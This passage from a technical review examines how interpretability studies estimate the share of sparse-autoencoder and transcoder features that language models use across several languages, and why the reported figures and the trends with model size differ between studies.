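| Kialy and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Slang, written independently | 3 | Jaccard index for the top 100 slang features | 8% to 14% at layer 9 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | Paragraphs translated by Claude | 3 | Features active anywhere in a paragraph | More than twice the proportion in Haiku |
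| Gidi and colleagues | Six open models | Short prompts about verb forms | 29 | Correlation between the attention heads that matter | 0.59 on average, where verbs change with the subject |

The studies that don't report an overall share can't show what percentage of features languages share, because they looked for features with a particular function. The other studies report fractions of different totals, which explains some of the apparent disagreements between them.

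### Why 503 in two million isn't a low figure

Andrylie and colleagues used dictionaries with 131,072 features at each of 16 layers, about 2.1 million in total. Only 1,043 features responded often enough to pass their filter, 540 in a single language and 503 in two or more. Those 503 are 0.02% of all the features but 48% of those that passed.

These features also make up a much larger share of the active features than of the whole dictionary. Each layer has about 31 of them, and the dictionary allows 32 active features per token at each layer. If each of the 31 were active on 30% of tokens (an invented figure), they would make up about 9 of the 32 active features on an average token.

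Andrylie and colleagues also suppressed the features common to all 15 languages, which made the model worse at predicting text in every language. At the strongest setting, perplexity rose by 10% in English and French and by 26% in Turkish and Bulgarian. The effect was clearly larger in some languages than in others, although they describe it as even.

The number of features found depends partly on the length of the texts. The examples averaged about 40 tokens. A feature with an independent 10% chance of responding to each token would appear in 98.5% of 40-token examples, just above the filter's 98% threshold. With 20-token examples, it would appear in only 88% and be excluded. Researchers who used shorter sentences would probably find fewer features of both kinds.

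The source of the texts could also affect the estimates. Andrylie and colleagues used FLORES+, which professionals translated, and the training sets of PAWS-X and XNLI, which are mostly machine translations from English. Each language had between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, so the languages did not all have the same material. One feature they classify as English responds to fragments of casual conversation, and their examples of it come from XNLI. If another language's texts contained no conversation, a feature like this could look specific to English even if it would respond to conversation in that language too.

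### What does the 84% measure?

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports the highest figures. The researchers trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and raised the English share of the training text from 20% to 90%. They then listed each language's common features, which had to respond to at least 3% of tokens. For French, the overlap with English is

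$$\frac{|F_{\text{French}} \cap F_{\text{English}}|}{|F_{\text{French}}|}$$

This fraction rose from about 77% to 84% as the share of English grew, and the figures for the other three languages were similar. The fraction is higher than the Jaccard index because its denominator is the size of one list, not of both lists combined. If the French and English lists are equally long, 77% and 84% correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.63 and 0.72.

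A more serious problem with the figures is that the paper's definition would put the overlap between languages close to zero. According to the paper, a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the text sequences it responds to are in that language. Each sequence is in one language, so a feature could belong to both French and English only if exactly half of its sequences were French and the other half English. Almost no feature would meet that condition.

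The reported figures must come from some other rule, which someone could identify from the researchers' released code. Until someone does, it is hard to say what the rise from 77% to 84% means.

Even if we take 84% at face value, it is compatible with 503 in two million. For example, in a dictionary of two million features, 300 could respond often to French and 300 to English, with 252 responding often to both. Those 252 would be 84% of the features that respond often to each language, but only 0.013% of the dictionary.

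Another measure in the same paper is better defined because it doesn't need a rule for which language a feature belongs to. The researchers counted how many sequences each feature responded to in each language, using 600,000 short sequences divided equally among the five languages. They then converted the counts to an entropy score between 0 and 1. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally often in all five languages scores 1.

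In the 12-layer models, the average score was higher in the middle layers than at either end, whatever the mixture of languages. This was also true of a model trained without any English, which is good evidence that a model doesn't need English to develop features that respond in several languages. But the sequences were not translations of each other, so the result doesn't establish that those features respond to the same meanings.

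### A "language-specific" feature can work in several languages

Researchers also use different rules to identify features specific to one language. Deng and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were, on average, in one language than in the other nine. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. The top-two lists for French and Spanish therefore had a Jaccard index of at least 1/3 in those layers, even though every feature on them counted as language-specific.

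Response rates can also be misleading. Andrylie and colleagues classified one feature as Turkish because it often responded to Turkish, but it also responds to verb endings in Romance languages. Another feature, which they classified as Japanese, responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. They might have classified some features differently if they had sorted them by how strongly they respond instead of how often.

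The text around a word also affects which features the word activates. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that ended in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French noun activated the Spanish features more, and the French features less, than it did on its own. Estimates may therefore differ between lists of single words, sentences that contain the same words, and prompts that mix languages, such as requests for a translation.

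The number of features researchers select for a task affects how much overlap they find between languages. Bayazit and colleagues examined the ten features with the most influence on whether BLOOM chose the correct verb form. If two languages' top-ten lists shared eight features, their Jaccard index would be 8/12, or 0.67. But the features missing from each list might rank eleventh and twelfth, with almost as much influence as the tenth. A longer list would reduce the effect of these small differences in rank, but it would also include features that matter less for the task.

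### Dictionaries trained mainly on English

An SAE can only represent a model's activity with the features it learned in its own training. For Llama, Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs trained mostly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian text, and they tested ten other languages, including Thai, Hindi and Korean. For Gemma 2, they used SAEs that Google had trained mainly on English.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on too little text in some languages could raise the estimate of shared features. Suppose a model has separate directions for rain in Thai and in English. An SAE trained on very little Thai may never learn a Thai rain feature, and may use the English one as the nearest match. The two languages would then appear to share a rain feature, even though the model represents rain separately in each.

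Having plenty of English text in an SAE's training data could also lower the estimate of shared features. The SAE might learn separate features for drizzle, storms and weather forecasts, while Thai text about rain activates only one general feature. Most of the English features would then have no Thai counterpart, even if the model represented rain in much the same way in both languages.

Andrylie and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for an odd result: changing the activity of English features had less effect than changing the activity of other languages' features. Since English dominates the training text of both the model and the SAEs, they suspect that English features are more specialised and don't always respond often enough to pass the filter.

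The SAEs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* used transcoders trained equally on all five languages and still found fewer very common features for the dominant language. The researchers think English is the default output language, so the model needs fewer features to signal it.

Neither paper measures how much an English-heavy dictionary changes the overlap. Researchers could test this by training two dictionaries of the same size on one model, one with mainly English text and the other with equal amounts of each language, and comparing the overlaps for the same sentences. Bayazit and colleagues chose a reasonable compromise for BLOOM by sampling text from its ten main languages in proportion to their share of its training data. A dictionary trained this way reflects what the model learned, but it may still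 describe smaller languages less precisely.

### Does sharing grow with model size?

The best-known evidence that sharing rises with model size is Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. But this compares only two models, so we can't tell whether sharing rises steadily with size, or whether size causes the difference.

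Gidi and colleagues tested more models, but on a much narrower task. Their prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:", followed by a pronoun, in each of 29 languages. For example, they ran one prompt with "he" and another with "I". They copied the output of a single attention head from the "he" prompt into the "I" prompt and measured how far this moved the model towards the "he" verb form. Repeating this for every head gave a map of which heads mattered in each language, and they calculated how strongly the maps correlated across languages.

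The correlation averaged 0.59 among languages whose verbs change with the subject, such as Spanish and Finnish, though it varied widely between pairs. These languages had less in common with languages like Swedish and Chinese, whose verbs stay the same. English was more similar to Spanish and Finnish when the verb needed an ending, as in "he speaks", than when it didn't. The verbs came from databases for each language, so translated style can't explain the similarity.

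To study size, Gidi and colleagues tested 12 models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using a smaller set of languages. They found that similarity did not consistently rise or fall as models got larger. It rose in some model families and levelled off or changed little in others. Models that were more accurate in a language didn't reliably show more similarity either.

This result shows that larger models don't always share more between languages, at least for these attention heads. It doesn't refute Anthropic's finding, because only three of the families included more than one size (BLOOM had five, Qwen2 three and Gemma 2 two). Models of every size might also use the same heads for verb endings in different languages, while their features for the content of a paragraph became more similar across languages as the models grew.

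Gidi and colleagues' choice of prompts could hide part of an effect of model size. They kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly, which is sensible for studying how it succeeds. But if smaller models share less between languages mainly when they fail, this filter removes the cases where the difference would appear. The filter also leaves each model with a different set of verbs and languages. Comparing only verbs that every model gets right would fix this mismatch, but it would still exclude the failures.

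Training may matter as much as size. Gidi and colleagues examined a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters at eight stages of training and found that the similarity between languages tended to increase. In a smaller BLOOM model, Bayazit and colleagues found that features for particular tokens and languages gradually gave way to more general ones. Neither model changed size during training. If Haiku had more training than the smaller model it was compared with, or a different mixture of languages, that could explain some of the gap between them.

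*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* claims that models need a minimum size before their middle layers become more multilingual than the rest. The pattern appeared in 12-layer models but not in a 4-layer one. However, the 12-layer models were trained on web text and the 4-layer model on simple stories translated into all five languages, so the difference could come from the number of layers, the training text or both.

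### How the choice of texts could create or hide a trend

Even if two models differed only in size, the test material could affect them differently. Nobody seems to have measured these effects, and each could raise or lower the larger model's estimate relative to the smaller one's.

Poor translations could make sharing seem to rise with model size, because a larger model may be better at recovering their intended meaning. Suppose that good translations have an overlap with English of 0.40 in both a small model and a large one, while poor translations have an overlap of 0.20 in the small model and 0.32 in the large one. If a quarter of the texts are poor translations, the average overlap is 0.35 in the small model and 0.38 in the large one.

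An outright mistranslation could have the opposite effect. For the mistranslated Jinghpaw sentence about police and houses, a small model might represent little more than the police and the road, which are also in the English. A large model might represent the whole sentence, including the houses, so its features would overlap less with those for the English.

Ambiguous words could raise or lower the estimate as models grow. A larger model may be better at using context to recognize that the French word "avocat" means "lawyer" rather than "avocado", which would raise the overlap with "lawyer". In a list of single words, though, a larger model that knows more meanings may activate features for all of them, which would lower the overlap.

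Larger models can also memorise more of their training text, which may include FLORES. Memorising FLORES could raise the overlap if a model has learned a sentence together with its translation, or lower it if the model has learned only the English.

A larger model might also represent any two wordings of the same idea more similarly, even within English. In an invented example, both models have a baseline of 0.10. The overlap between an English text and its translation is 0.30 in the small model and 0.42 in the large one, a rise of 40%. But the paraphrase ceiling also rises, from 0.50 to 0.74. The translation is then halfway from the baseline to the ceiling in both models:

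$$\frac{0.30-0.10}{0.50-0.10}=\frac{0.42-0.10}{0.74-0.10}=0.50$$

The large model has become less sensitive to wording, and changing the language costs it the same fraction of the overlap as before.

Each of these explanations needs its own control.

| Possible cause of a size trend | Control | Result that would support a real rise in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding of poor translations | Have native speakers correct the texts, and test both versions | The rise is as large with the corrected texts |
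| Better handling of ambiguous words | Test words with one meaning separately | The rise also appears for these words |
| Memorised texts | Commission new texts and translations after the models' training ends | The rise also appears with the new texts |
| Less sensitivity to wording | Measure the baseline and paraphrase ceiling in every model | The translation moves closer to the ceiling |

Researchers would also need comparable dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, all trained with the same general method on Qwen's own data. For most of the models, the number of features grows with model width, from about 32,000 to 80,000. The larger dictionaries could hide a rise in sharing, since Karne found lower overlaps with a larger dictionary.

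Two of the models, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 30B, avoid this problem because each has a dictionary of about 32,000 features, of which 50 can be active at a time. But the 30B model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of it, and a higher overlap could come from this design as well as from the model's size.
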